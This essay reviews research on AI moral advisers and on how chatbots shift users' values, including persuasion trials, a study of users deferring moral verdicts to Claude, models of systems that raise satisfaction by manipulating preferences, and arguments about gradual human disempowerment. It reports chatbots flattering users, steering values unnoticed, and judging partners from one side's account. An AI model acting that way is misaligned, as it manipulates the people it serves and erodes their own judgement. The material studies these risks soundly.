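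In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a modest kind of assistant, an "artificial moral advisor". Users would give it the principles they want to live by, and it would work out which option fits those principles best. If Ana ranks avoiding harm to animals first, her health second and taste last, she could predict that the advisor would recommend lentils. It would help her more when she lacks a fact, for example by telling her that the eggs in the omelette she orders as a compromise come from caged hens.

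The same adviser would approve the chicken for a man who cares only about taste. Galatolo and colleagues object that an assistant that applies whatever principles its users already hold may become an echo chamber. Giubilini and Savulescu would rule out some principles, such as maximising other people's suffering, but whoever decides which principles to exclude is taking a moral position on the users' behalf. Users would also do little of the thinking, since the adviser gives them a finished recommendation.

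The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers (2020) want users to do more. Their Socratic assistant asks questions and supplies relevant considerations, but gives no verdicts. Ana needed two weeks of salads to learn on her own that she mostly wants something hot. She might have realised this in a minute if the assistant had asked what she enjoys about chicken. It could also ask the man who cares only about taste whether he would mind someone keeping a dog in a hen's cage. An adviser limited to his stated principles would have no reason to raise the subject.

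Galatolo and colleagues prefer this design but complain that Lara and Deckers never specify how the assistant should reason. In their version, the user describes a dilemma, and the system lists the possible actions and their likely consequences. It then works out what abstract values, such as loyalty or fairness, require in that situation. For Ana, compassion might become "don't order chicken when you could just as easily have lentils". Finally, it compares the actions with these requirements and shows its reasoning. The system starts from values because fixed rules such as "do not lie" all seem to have exceptions. When the researchers tested openly available language models on this kind of reasoning, performance varied widely. The models were especially weak at abductive reasoning, or finding the most plausible interpretation when no conclusion strictly follows.

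The Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus worries about a less visible influence, and describes a dilemma in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). People who do without AI may find life too complicated to manage and lose control of it, but those who use it may let a system arrange their options, and whoever arranges the options can nudge them towards one. For example, a food app could show Ana the lentils first and put the chicken three screens down. She would order less chicken, and might be pleased about it, but she would hardly have made the decision herself. Koralus wants developers to build AI for open-ended inquiry, modelled on Socratic dialogue, so that people stay in control of their own judgements. Such an assistant would show Ana both dishes plainly and help her examine her reasons, including any she had picked up from the assistant.

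All of these assistants would still have to choose what to mention and in what order. A question about hens directs Ana's attention to hens. If the order of two trolley cases can change which principles a professional philosopher endorses, the order of an assistant's questions could plausibly change what Ana concludes. Only trials can show how large these effects are.

### AI-guided reflection before a discussion

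The most favourable trial is the one described earlier, in which people prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with an AI system, writing alone or watching an unrelated video. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT built something close to a Socratic assistant by instructing a language model to stay neutral, reply in two or three sentences, and avoid pressuring anyone to change their mind. The 1,173 participants then met in 391 groups to discuss a policy, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public.

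The AI-guided groups had better discussions than the video groups (by 0.31 standard deviations) and the groups of writers (by 0.27). About 62% of the AI-guided groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, where the advantage over the video groups was 0.38 standard deviations. In groups without opposing views, reflecting with AI made no detectable difference.

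Before the discussion, people who had used the AI also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents than the writers did ($d = 0.15$) and a better understanding of their opponents' reasons ($d = 0.17$). The writers held slightly more extreme positions than the people who had watched the video. Most such differences shrank after the discussion, perhaps because the AI had already given people part of what a discussion offers.

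The trial also gives some reassurance that the AI did not steer people. During the reflection stage, 30% of the AI users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those watching the video. But by the end of the discussion, all three groups had moved about equally far, and the direction of change didn't differ between them. Li and colleagues conclude that the AI did not systematically steer people. The AI could still have pushed different people in opposite directions without changing the average, but a strong push towards one side of these policies would probably have been detected.

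The discussions improved, but nobody tested whether the participants' values or final opinions did, and a group can argue well and respectfully while agreeing on a terrible policy. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favored habits of speech that it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second Google model and had people check 108 messages. These checks reduce this concern, but independent human scoring of all the discussions would have been better.

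### Neutral conversations that shifted values

Another trial used a similar assistant and measured participants' values directly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers facing three real dilemmas. In one, a 23-year-old has agreed to rent a place two hours from home, although his family relies on him to pay half its rent and look after a younger sibling with a learning disability. After writing each piece of advice, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated how much each person resembled them.

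For the second dilemma, 150 participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed these systems to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend anything. The instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations, on the same screen and under the same "thinking partner" label. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants, so no single dilemma could account for the results.

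The researchers scored each person on a scale that sets personal values against social ones:

$$\frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}$$

OC stands for openness to change, such as wanting independence, and SE for self-enhancement, such as wanting achievement or power. CO stands for conservation, which includes security and tradition, and ST for self-transcendence, or concern for others and nature. Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A score above zero means personal values count for more.

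All the groups slightly favored social values at the start. After the conversations, the groups that had talked with an AI system moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the readers did ($d = 0.37$ to 0.51), and they now favored personal values. By the end of the next task, they barely differed from the readers. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell.

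This was a brief change in what people emphasised, and it may not have been a mistake. Someone who talks through the 23-year-old's position might reasonably come to take his own needs more seriously. But participants thought the study was about giving advice and assessing AI, and they had not asked anyone to change their priorities. The shift was therefore steering by the definition used here, although nobody intended it.

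Rahman and colleagues suspect that the three systems reflect the individualist outlook of the Western societies that produced much of their training data. That would explain why all three moved people in nearly the same direction, but the trial didn't establish the cause. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may account for some of the shift. The researchers didn't score which course of action people recommended, so it is unclear whether the 23-year-old would have received different advice.

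Participants could not have protected themselves by avoiding a system they disliked, because they rated all three favourably, and how much they liked or trusted a system didn't reliably predict how far their values shifted. They reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote, but their advice did not become more alike overall. Someone checking the finished texts for signs that AI was making everyone think the same would have missed the common shift in values.

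The effect was about as large as in experiments designed to change people's values. In one such experiment, cited by Rahman and colleagues, people spent 30 minutes convincing themselves to care about others, and researchers could still detect the effects four weeks later. So a short-lived shift after a neutral conversation doesn't show that the effects of a longer or more deliberate conversation would also fade.

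### Chatbots told to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a deliberate attempt to change people's moral judgments with a chatbot. Fifty-three young adults recruited through the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class and a judge hearing a friend's case. After rating each act, participants talked with the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For half of the acts, the chatbot argued for a lower rating if the first one was above 5, and for a higher one if it was below 5. For the other half, it discussed unrelated subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

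When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7. Ratings hardly changed after the unrelated conversations.

These results need confirmation in a larger trial. Only 47 people returned after two weeks, and the figures for strictness come from just 26, because the others had not rated any of the relevant acts below 5. Another difficulty is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is where extreme ratings tend to go anyway. Suppose someone first gives an act a rating of $x$, the average rating is $\mu$, and first and second ratings have a correlation of $r$ and the same spread. Without any persuasion, the expected second rating is

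$$\mu + r(x - \mu)$$

Initial ratings in this study averaged about 6. If $r$ were 0.8, acts first rated 7.5 would average 7.2 the second time, and acts first rated 3.2 would average about 3.8. This drift would account for roughly half of the immediate changes. The unrelated conversations are a weak check because acts in that half of the study had ratings on both sides of the middle, so opposite drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled the problem out. A firmer test would leave some people with extreme ratings alone and compare them with the people the chatbot tried to persuade.

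Teng and colleagues also claim more than they measured. They describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion because participants found the persuasive chatbot and the chatty one equally likeable and convincing. Asking participants whether they had noticed anything would have been a better test. The title refers to moral values, but participants changed their judgements of particular acts. Their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently.

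Other research makes the general finding more believable. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote about a social issue with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The writers' attitudes shifted toward that side, most of them didn't notice, and warning them didn't help. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with a language model durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 that language models can also talk people into such beliefs. So a lasting change of mind isn't evidence that the new view is better supported.

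AI systems may also be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that the influence can extend to behaviour. But, as with the written arguments for giving to charity, an appeal can succeed without being sound, and a company could use the same ability to persuade Ana to eat more chicken.

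### What people ask AI to judge

In these trials, researchers decided what the AI was for. When people decide for themselves, some ask for the verdicts that a Socratic assistant would withhold. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had other versions of Claude read and classify the conversations.

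Among other things, they looked for the *potential for value judgement distortion*, where a user hands over moral judgements in a way that could let the AI system's values override the user's own. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks what the system thinks is right, while in a severe one, the user does so systematically, with statements such as "I only trust your ethical guidance".

Anthropic puts the severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Mild cases are far more common. For each of the three kinds of distortion that the researchers studied, the others being distorted beliefs and distorted actions, the rate was between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Severe cases are rare, but AI systems hold a great many conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use to illustrate the scale, would have

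$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{2{,}100} \approx 48{,}000$$

severe cases every day. Problems were concentrated in personal subjects. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development.

The users in these cases mostly wanted a judgement. They asked whether they were in the wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they rarely disputed the answer. Claude heard only one side, but it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It seldom asked what the users themselves wanted from a relationship.

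The researchers found potential for distortion, but no case in which someone had clearly ended up with a value judgement that wasn't their own. They stress that this proves little, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The classifications are also approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels.

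Commercial incentives may favour assistants that give verdicts over those that ask questions. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers could not establish. Developers who train their systems on such ratings may end up with an assistant that tells Ana she is right rather than one that asks her why she thinks so. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply want to defer. That wish deserves some respect, but a thumbs-up given immediately doesn't show what the user will think of the advice a year later.

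### Does moral judgement weaken without use?

Galatolo and colleagues repeat a common worry that people who let machines judge for them will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Losing a skill does not always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. They think the loss matters when people need the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what they care about, or to act on it. Moral judgement seems to be such a skill. People would also need it to notice that an assistant's moral advice had become worse.

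The best evidence on loss of skill comes from other fields. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot while they practised mathematics, and gave others a version that relied on hints from their teachers and withheld the answers. A third group had only their books and notes. The study included nearly a thousand students. In practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the hints scored about the same as those who had never had it.

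This trial shows that students learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The closest evidence on skill loss concerns experienced doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths 28% of the time before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so some other change at the clinics may explain the drop.

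No trial has yet followed people's moral judgement over months of relying on AI. Moral judgement might hold up better than skill in mathematics or colonoscopy, because people use it all day, mostly without a machine. But any decline might be harder to notice, because no exam or biopsy would reveal the mistakes. If the mathematics trial is a guide, an assistant that asks questions is safer than one that gives verdicts. But the students who had hints did very well in practice and no better than average in the exam, so even good questions may help more with the current decision than with a person's later judgement.

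### Telling help from steering

Any assistant worth talking to will influence people, so a ban on influence would also rule out help. In a workshop paper, in *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form preferences partly through the tools they use, so AI developers should take responsibility for how their systems change what people want. They propose that an AI system may try to make a person's life go better, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

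- Inner coherence: the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, longer-term goals, identity and values against each other. An app that tempted Ana with pictures of roast chicken would fail.
- Reflective endorsement: when the person looks back, she should still support the way things went.
- Bounded influence: the system shouldn't change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with how they would otherwise have developed.
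- Epistemic integrity: it shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

These overlap with the four questions at the end of the discussion of standards, but the limit on influence is new. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under some baseline, such as having no system at all. Kanwal and Tran require that

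$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

The first condition limits total influence over the whole period, and the second limits it at any one time. A change that lasts therefore uses more of the budget $B$ than one that fades. If researchers measured once a day, a 0.4-point shift that was gone by the next day would count as 0.4, and the same shift lasting two weeks would count as 5.6.

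The table applies the criteria to the three trials.

| Criterion | Li and colleagues: guided reflection | Rahman and colleagues: thinking partner | Teng and colleagues: persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Reflective endorsement | Nobody asked | Nobody asked | Nobody asked |
| Bounded influence | Opinions ended up about as far from where they began as without AI | A shift of 0.31 to 0.43 points, gone by the next task | A shift that seems to have lasted two weeks |
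| Epistemic integrity | Accuracy of beliefs not tested | Accuracy of beliefs not tested | Accuracy of beliefs not tested |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Probably passes, since the AI left conclusions to the user | Passes by design, although priorities still shifted | Fails, since the chatbot had a fixed aim for each rating |

Much of the table is blank because the researchers were studying other questions. As a result, these trials can't show whether AI improved anyone's preferences. They show how much people's views changed and sometimes how long the change lasted.

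How far someone's preferences shift is a poor guide on its own. A limit strict enough to stop Teng's chatbot might also rule out the philosophy lesson that made students more likely to think factory farming wrong. Kanwal and Tran leave open both the limits and the baseline. For a teaching system, they suggest that the right baseline may be a human tutor rather than no teaching. They also admit that leaving people alone works badly as a baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Under a stricter rule, from earlier research by Carroll and colleagues, a system's behaviour would be acceptable only if it were at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes that test, so in practice the rule would often recommend it.

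Endorsement also has a familiar weakness, because Kanwal and Tran judge it by the preferences the person has at the end, and a thorough enough manipulation would change those as well. Researchers could partly address this by asking people beforehand which kinds of change they would welcome. Ana could say that she would be glad to lose her taste for chicken but would hate to stop caring about hens. Months later, researchers could show her the conversations that changed her mind, explain any aim the system had, and ask her again.

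It would also help to find out what the influence depended on. Researchers could test this by giving similar people assistants with opposite instructions and seeing whether their views converge. If Ana changes her mind because of a fact about hens, an assistant with the opposite leanings should have trouble moving her the other way, provided that she hears the same fact. If she ends up wherever the assistant leans, its leanings are changing her mind, rather than the merits of the question. Teng's chatbot would probably fail this test, because its direction depended only on the participant's first rating. It could persuade one person that the teacher with the ruler had done worse than they thought, and another that the same teacher had done less wrong. Both of them could have moved closer to the truth only if the right answer lay somewhere between their ratings, and the chatbot could not determine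 whether it did.

Ana can't run a trial on herself, but she could write down what she thinks before the conversation and wait a day after it before acting. Rahman and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone using AI to find out what people value should measure those values before the conversation or some time after it. If their result holds more widely, a day's delay would let a passing change of emphasis fade, and Ana would keep whatever she had learned about hens. If the changes that Teng and colleagues measured after two weeks are real, waiting would protect her much less from a system designed to persuade her.

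## Limits set by far more capable machines

Waiting a day before acting helps Ana only if she can understand the choice once the conversation has faded. A machine far more capable than any person might have options she could never understand. Changing what she wants might also be easier for the machine than providing it. She might even end up with excellent preferences and no power to act on them. These problems would remain even if people became very good at improving their preferences.

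### Instructions from ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would have options that nobody has thought of and that would fit human concepts badly. People would then struggle to give it sensible instructions, even if it obeyed them. Nobody can give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, so he uses an analogy in which ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks which instructions would turn out well by the ants' own standards.

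He tries out seven arrangements, each written as a short memoir by one of the humans. In the first, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study anything beyond these tasks, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills whole colonies. In the second, people have a free hand and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land, then release the animals beside the ant hills and kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In most stories about machines that follow instructions too literally, the reader can at least see what the instructions should have said.

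The next arrangements restrict what people may do, to prevent such surprises. When people may perform only the usual tasks, they identify the fungus killing the colonies but do nothing about it. When they may only give the ants information, they can't explain infection to them. When they may take only actions the ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the others but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In the sixth memoir, people may do anything except alter the ants' way of life, so they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants on Earth. This arrangement prevents the ants from living on other planets too, in slightly different hills, even if they would have liked to.

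In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides to send a few ants away at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The council is trying to extrapolate the ants' preferences, and Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, since ants that could understand space travel would have to be very different from real ants. If the council instead chose to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

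The antifungal and the spaceship raise different problems. An antifungal would help the ants get something they already seem to want, the survival of their colony. Patients often accept drugs they don't understand because they understand what it means to recover, and people could probably give a superintelligent machine useful instructions about outcomes they understand. A spaceship serves nothing that ants want. But the two problems can't be fully separated, because a method that nobody understands may have side effects that nobody thought to rule out, as the anteater farms show.

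The analogy may exaggerate the difficulty, because people can learn from teachers and know that there are things they don't understand. Conitzer considers the possibility that a talented person might always be able to grasp any one of an AI's ideas after a lifetime of study. He thinks this unlikely, partly because physicists still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. That is fairly weak evidence, since they use the theory very successfully without one. He also suspects that many researchers trying to make AI serve human interests have less capable AI in mind, and he thinks their methods may work for that.

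### Preferences about unfamiliar choices

Unlike ants, people who don't understand a question can still say how they would like others to settle it. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses such preferences in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. He wanted AI systems to work out what people want even though people are inconsistent. A *meta-preference* can be a second-order desire, such as Ana's wish not to want meat, or a preference about how one makes decisions.

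Armstrong would have the system start from a person's behaviour and then correct for whatever the person regards as a bias. For example, a diner might choose apple pie over blueberry, then switch to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most people would rather not choose like that, so they have a meta-preference that an option they don't take should not affect their choice between the others. But a polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, because she will switch slices if someone brings out an even larger one. She would rather keep her manners than obey the rule, which is a preference about a meta-preference. Armstrong would have the system follow the higher level whenever two levels conflict.

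Ana could use meta-preferences to prepare for options she has never heard of. She might accept any treatment that kept her healthy and left her able to change her mind, and ask the machine not to pursue other unfamiliar options until it could explain them to her. Similar instructions from the ants would have allowed the antifungal and probably prevented the anteater farms.

Her instructions are still in ordinary words, which might not fit a strange enough option. Suppose the machine could copy her mind, put the copies through a thousand different lives and merge what they had learned. It isn't clear whether that would keep her healthy, or whether the person who could later change her mind would still be Ana. She could add a rule about copies, because people have already imagined them, but she can't write rules for things that nobody has imagined. She could tell the machine to do nothing in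 those cases, and risk losing benefits as large as the antifungal was for the ants. Otherwise she would have to let the machine decide what her words mean, which would give it the job of Conitzer's council.

Armstrong recognises that an AI system could also shape people's meta-preferences through its choice of questions. He suggests using evidence the system can't influence, such as how someone behaved over the past year. That would protect Ana from leading questions, but her behaviour last year provides little evidence of what she would prefer among options that didn't exist then. He also wants the system to extrapolate cautiously and stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about. Meta-preferences are therefore most useful when a new case resembles an old one or can be left alone with little loss.

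### Satisfying wants by changing them

A machine that is supposed to give people what they want can succeed by providing it or by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with a man named Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob would hate to see them, and rates the experience at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each further dose at +100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at every one of $n$ steps, its total score is

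$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2)$$

If doing nothing scores zero, the two policies tie after two steps, and influencing Bob scores higher from the third step onwards. A system that maximised the satisfaction Bob felt at each moment would therefore make him a conspiracy theorist whenever it planned at least three steps ahead. It would not need a goal of promoting conspiracy theories, and Bob would report that he was very satisfied.

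The gain at each step can be small. Suppose an assistant could talk Ana out of caring about hens. This would cause her 100 points of annoyance, but her dinners would then be 1 point a day more satisfying because she no longer felt guilty. After 100 days, the added satisfaction would outweigh the annoyance. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which a system can permanently move someone from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average satisfaction would be higher after the change, a system that maximises felt satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will make the change.

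Carroll and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from the numbers alone which preferences should count. The numbers that describe Bob, whose later preferences come from manipulation, could also describe a girl who hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Using the original preferences may seem right for Bob, but most people would be glad that someone had made the girl go. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and the table shows what each would mean for Bob.

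| Preferences the system satisfies | What happens to Bob | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | He becomes a conspiracy theorist if the system plans three or more steps ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | He becomes one even if there is only one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Those he has at the start | The system leaves him alone | Locks in early mistakes |
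| Those he would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people to improve further |
| Those he has at each moment, if the system doesn't change how they develop | It leaves him alone | May permit almost no action |
| Those he has now, ignoring the future | It leaves him alone | Makes the system less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| A set that someone has judged to be correct | It depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
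| All those he might come to have, each at least as well satisfied as if the system did nothing | It leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Leaving Bob alone looks like a success only because he started out without a taste for conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, a system that satisfied his initial preferences would keep him one, and would even win him back if he began to have doubts. Satisfying initial preferences can also conflict with what a person later wants. In an example that Carroll and colleagues take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it. By his original preferences, the assistant should keep pushing him to write.

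Short planning horizons don't solve the problem either. Clickbait gets clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term has an incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to benefit from slower kinds of influence, such as the change in Bob.

Bob's numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues think that common training methods resemble the first two rows of the table. Some recommendation systems learn to maximise clicks over time, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give after seeing an answer, which rewards a chatbot for winning the rater over, for example by flattery. These methods match the rows only approximately, but chatbots do flatter their users, and the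 persuasion trials suggest that chatbots can also change people's moral judgements.

Meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, would help here. Bob could object in advance to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the girl could say that she would love to enjoy the piano. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out meta-preferences and suggest adding them. But if a system could change Bob's meta-preferences too, it would have to follow the ones he recorded at the start, and he could not correct any mistakes in them.

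Fixing a whole society's preferences at a certain date, such as just before superintelligent AI arrives, has a similar drawback. People living then would have given little thought to technologies they had never used, and some of their prejudices would last indefinitely. Averaging people's preferences over several decades would only slow the drift. Forbidding machines to lie, threaten or create addictions would be worthwhile, but it would still leave them much freedom in how they taught children and which true facts they mentioned. If genetic engineering could also alter what people want, their preferences could eventually move much further than upbringing and argument have ever taken them. The people at each stage might approve of the next small change, even if the result would have horrified the people at the beginning.

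Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wants are changing, even without a theory of how to do it. A good friend might encourage the girl to practise and try to talk Bob out of his interest in conspiracy theories. But friends have limited power over each other and can usually argue back. Neither would be true of a machine that was much more persuasive than Bob and also advised millions of other people.

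### Losing influence gradually

Even if nobody tampered with people's preferences, those preferences might stop having much effect. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described what they called *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over society little by little, without a sudden takeover by machines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises how this would happen in three areas. In the economy, AI systems would replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, AI systems would produce more and more of what people read and watch, and might exploit human weaknesses. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI would leave little room for democratic participation.

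Much of the argument depends on the fact that institutions now need people. Governments need taxpayers and companies need staff, so both have some reason to keep ordinary people reasonably content. A state that got its revenue from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder for people to keep it in another. For example, a government with great influence over culture could make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it would not be enough for each AI system to do what its designers intend. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

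Sharma and colleagues, who studied what people ask Claude to judge, suggest that before people have to compete with AI systems that work alone, they will probably have to compete with other people who use AI. Suppose a newspaper editor who lets an AI system make her moral judgements can publish ten times as much as one who makes his own. If readers and advertisers reward the larger output, the system's values will shape more of what people read, although every article still has a human editor.

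The most developed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by a critic who finds parts of the argument useful. The critic thinks that if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, power would probably become extremely concentrated, with some people still in charge. People would no longer earn wages, but some would own companies, land and computers, and AI could invest for them. Governments could tax any money that AI systems earned for themselves. AI might supply nearly all culture, but people with money would still decide what to buy. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

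The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would all lose power. Truthful AI advisers could warn them in advance, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI serves its owners well, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. Because the process would be gradual, people would also have time to understand it and respond.

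This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. But Ana lives on her wages, so her views about farming would matter much less than they do now, whether machines or a few hundred owners took over. If only a small elite kept its influence, only its preferences would shape the future, however wise everyone else had become.

The reply also assumes that powerful people would keep wanting the truth. Wealth doesn't guarantee that, since rich people fall for bad ideas too. The critic relies on this weakness when trying to strengthen the argument. With about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others adapting their systems, people could choose assistants that flattered them and played down the long-term risks. Those who profited from giving AI more freedom would adopt beliefs that justified it, such as that nobody should judge what an AI system does with its resources. More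 careful people would use AI less and own a shrinking share of the economy.

Even a small advantage could have a large effect over time. Suppose careful and careless owners start with equal wealth, which grows by 4% a year for the careful and 6% for the careless. After a century, the careful owners' share of the total would be

$$\frac{1.04^{100}}{1.04^{100} + 1.06^{100}} \approx 0.13$$

or 13%. The critic doubts that the competitive pressure would be this strong or last so long, because governments can regulate companies and good AI advice would make cooperation easier. People could also slow AI development itself, whereas *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. These defences depend on people recognising the danger and wanting to stop it while they still have the power to do so.

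### When moral AI rewards selfish people

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI systems that refuse to do anything wrong on their users' behalf. In the model, these systems increase cooperation but also make cooperative people rarer.

In the model, people meet at random and make a single deal, in which each can be fair or cheat. In the paper's example, each earns 3 if both are fair and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the victim gets nothing. Selfish people care only about their earnings, so they always cheat if they can. Cooperators get an extra 3 points of satisfaction when both sides are fair. That makes a fair deal worth 6 to them, so they would rather be fair to a fair partner than cheat for 5. But nobody can see which type anyone else is, and being fair makes sense for a cooperator only if her partner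 has at least a 50% chance of being fair too.

Suppose a third of the population are cooperators. Without AI, they can't expect enough fairness from others, so everyone cheats and earns 1. Now suppose people make deals through AI agents, and can choose either an unrestricted agent or a moral one that is unable to cheat. Everyone can see which kind the other side is using. A cooperator who meets a moral agent knows that it will be fair, so she is fair in return. If $x$ is the cooperators' share of the population, the fraction of them who choose the moral agent is

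$$1 - \frac{1-x}{5x}$$

When $x$ is one third, this comes to 60% of cooperators, or 20% of the whole population. The model then gives these average earnings:

| | Share of population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators with a moral agent | 20% | 1.0 |
| Cooperators with an unrestricted agent | 13% | 1.4 |
| Selfish people | 67% | 1.8 |

Nobody earns less than before, and cooperators with a moral agent also get satisfaction from some fair deals. But selfish people gain most, because they can cheat anyone whose agent can't cheat back. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more gradually becomes more common, as might happen if people imitated those who did well. Cooperators therefore become rarer, and a promise to be fair is worthwhile less often because fewer people return it. Once cooperators fall to a sixth of the population, nobody chooses the moral agent. Everyone cheats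 and earns 1 again, and the cooperators' share stops falling.

Suppose a large-scale attempt to improve preferences, such as compassion courses, raised the cooperators' share from a sixth to a third. In this model, the improvement would last without the moral agent, but it wouldn't change how people behaved. With the agent present, people would behave better for a while, but the improvement would gradually disappear.

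Flaws in the technology change how far the share of cooperators falls. If people could see the other side's choice of agent only half the time, the moral agent would be less useful, and the share would stop falling at a third of the population. If a moral agent let its user cheat one time in ten, it would remain attractive for longer, and the share would fall to about 15.5%, slightly lower than with flawless technology.

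A right to refuse deals makes a larger difference. Suppose that people can walk away after seeing the other side's agent, and that anyone left without a deal earns less than the 3 points from a fair one. Then one stable outcome is that everyone uses a moral agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use moral agents too, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Selfish people and cooperators both earn 3, so cooperators stop becoming rarer. They don't become more common either, because selfish people earn at least as much as cooperators in every stable outcome of the model.

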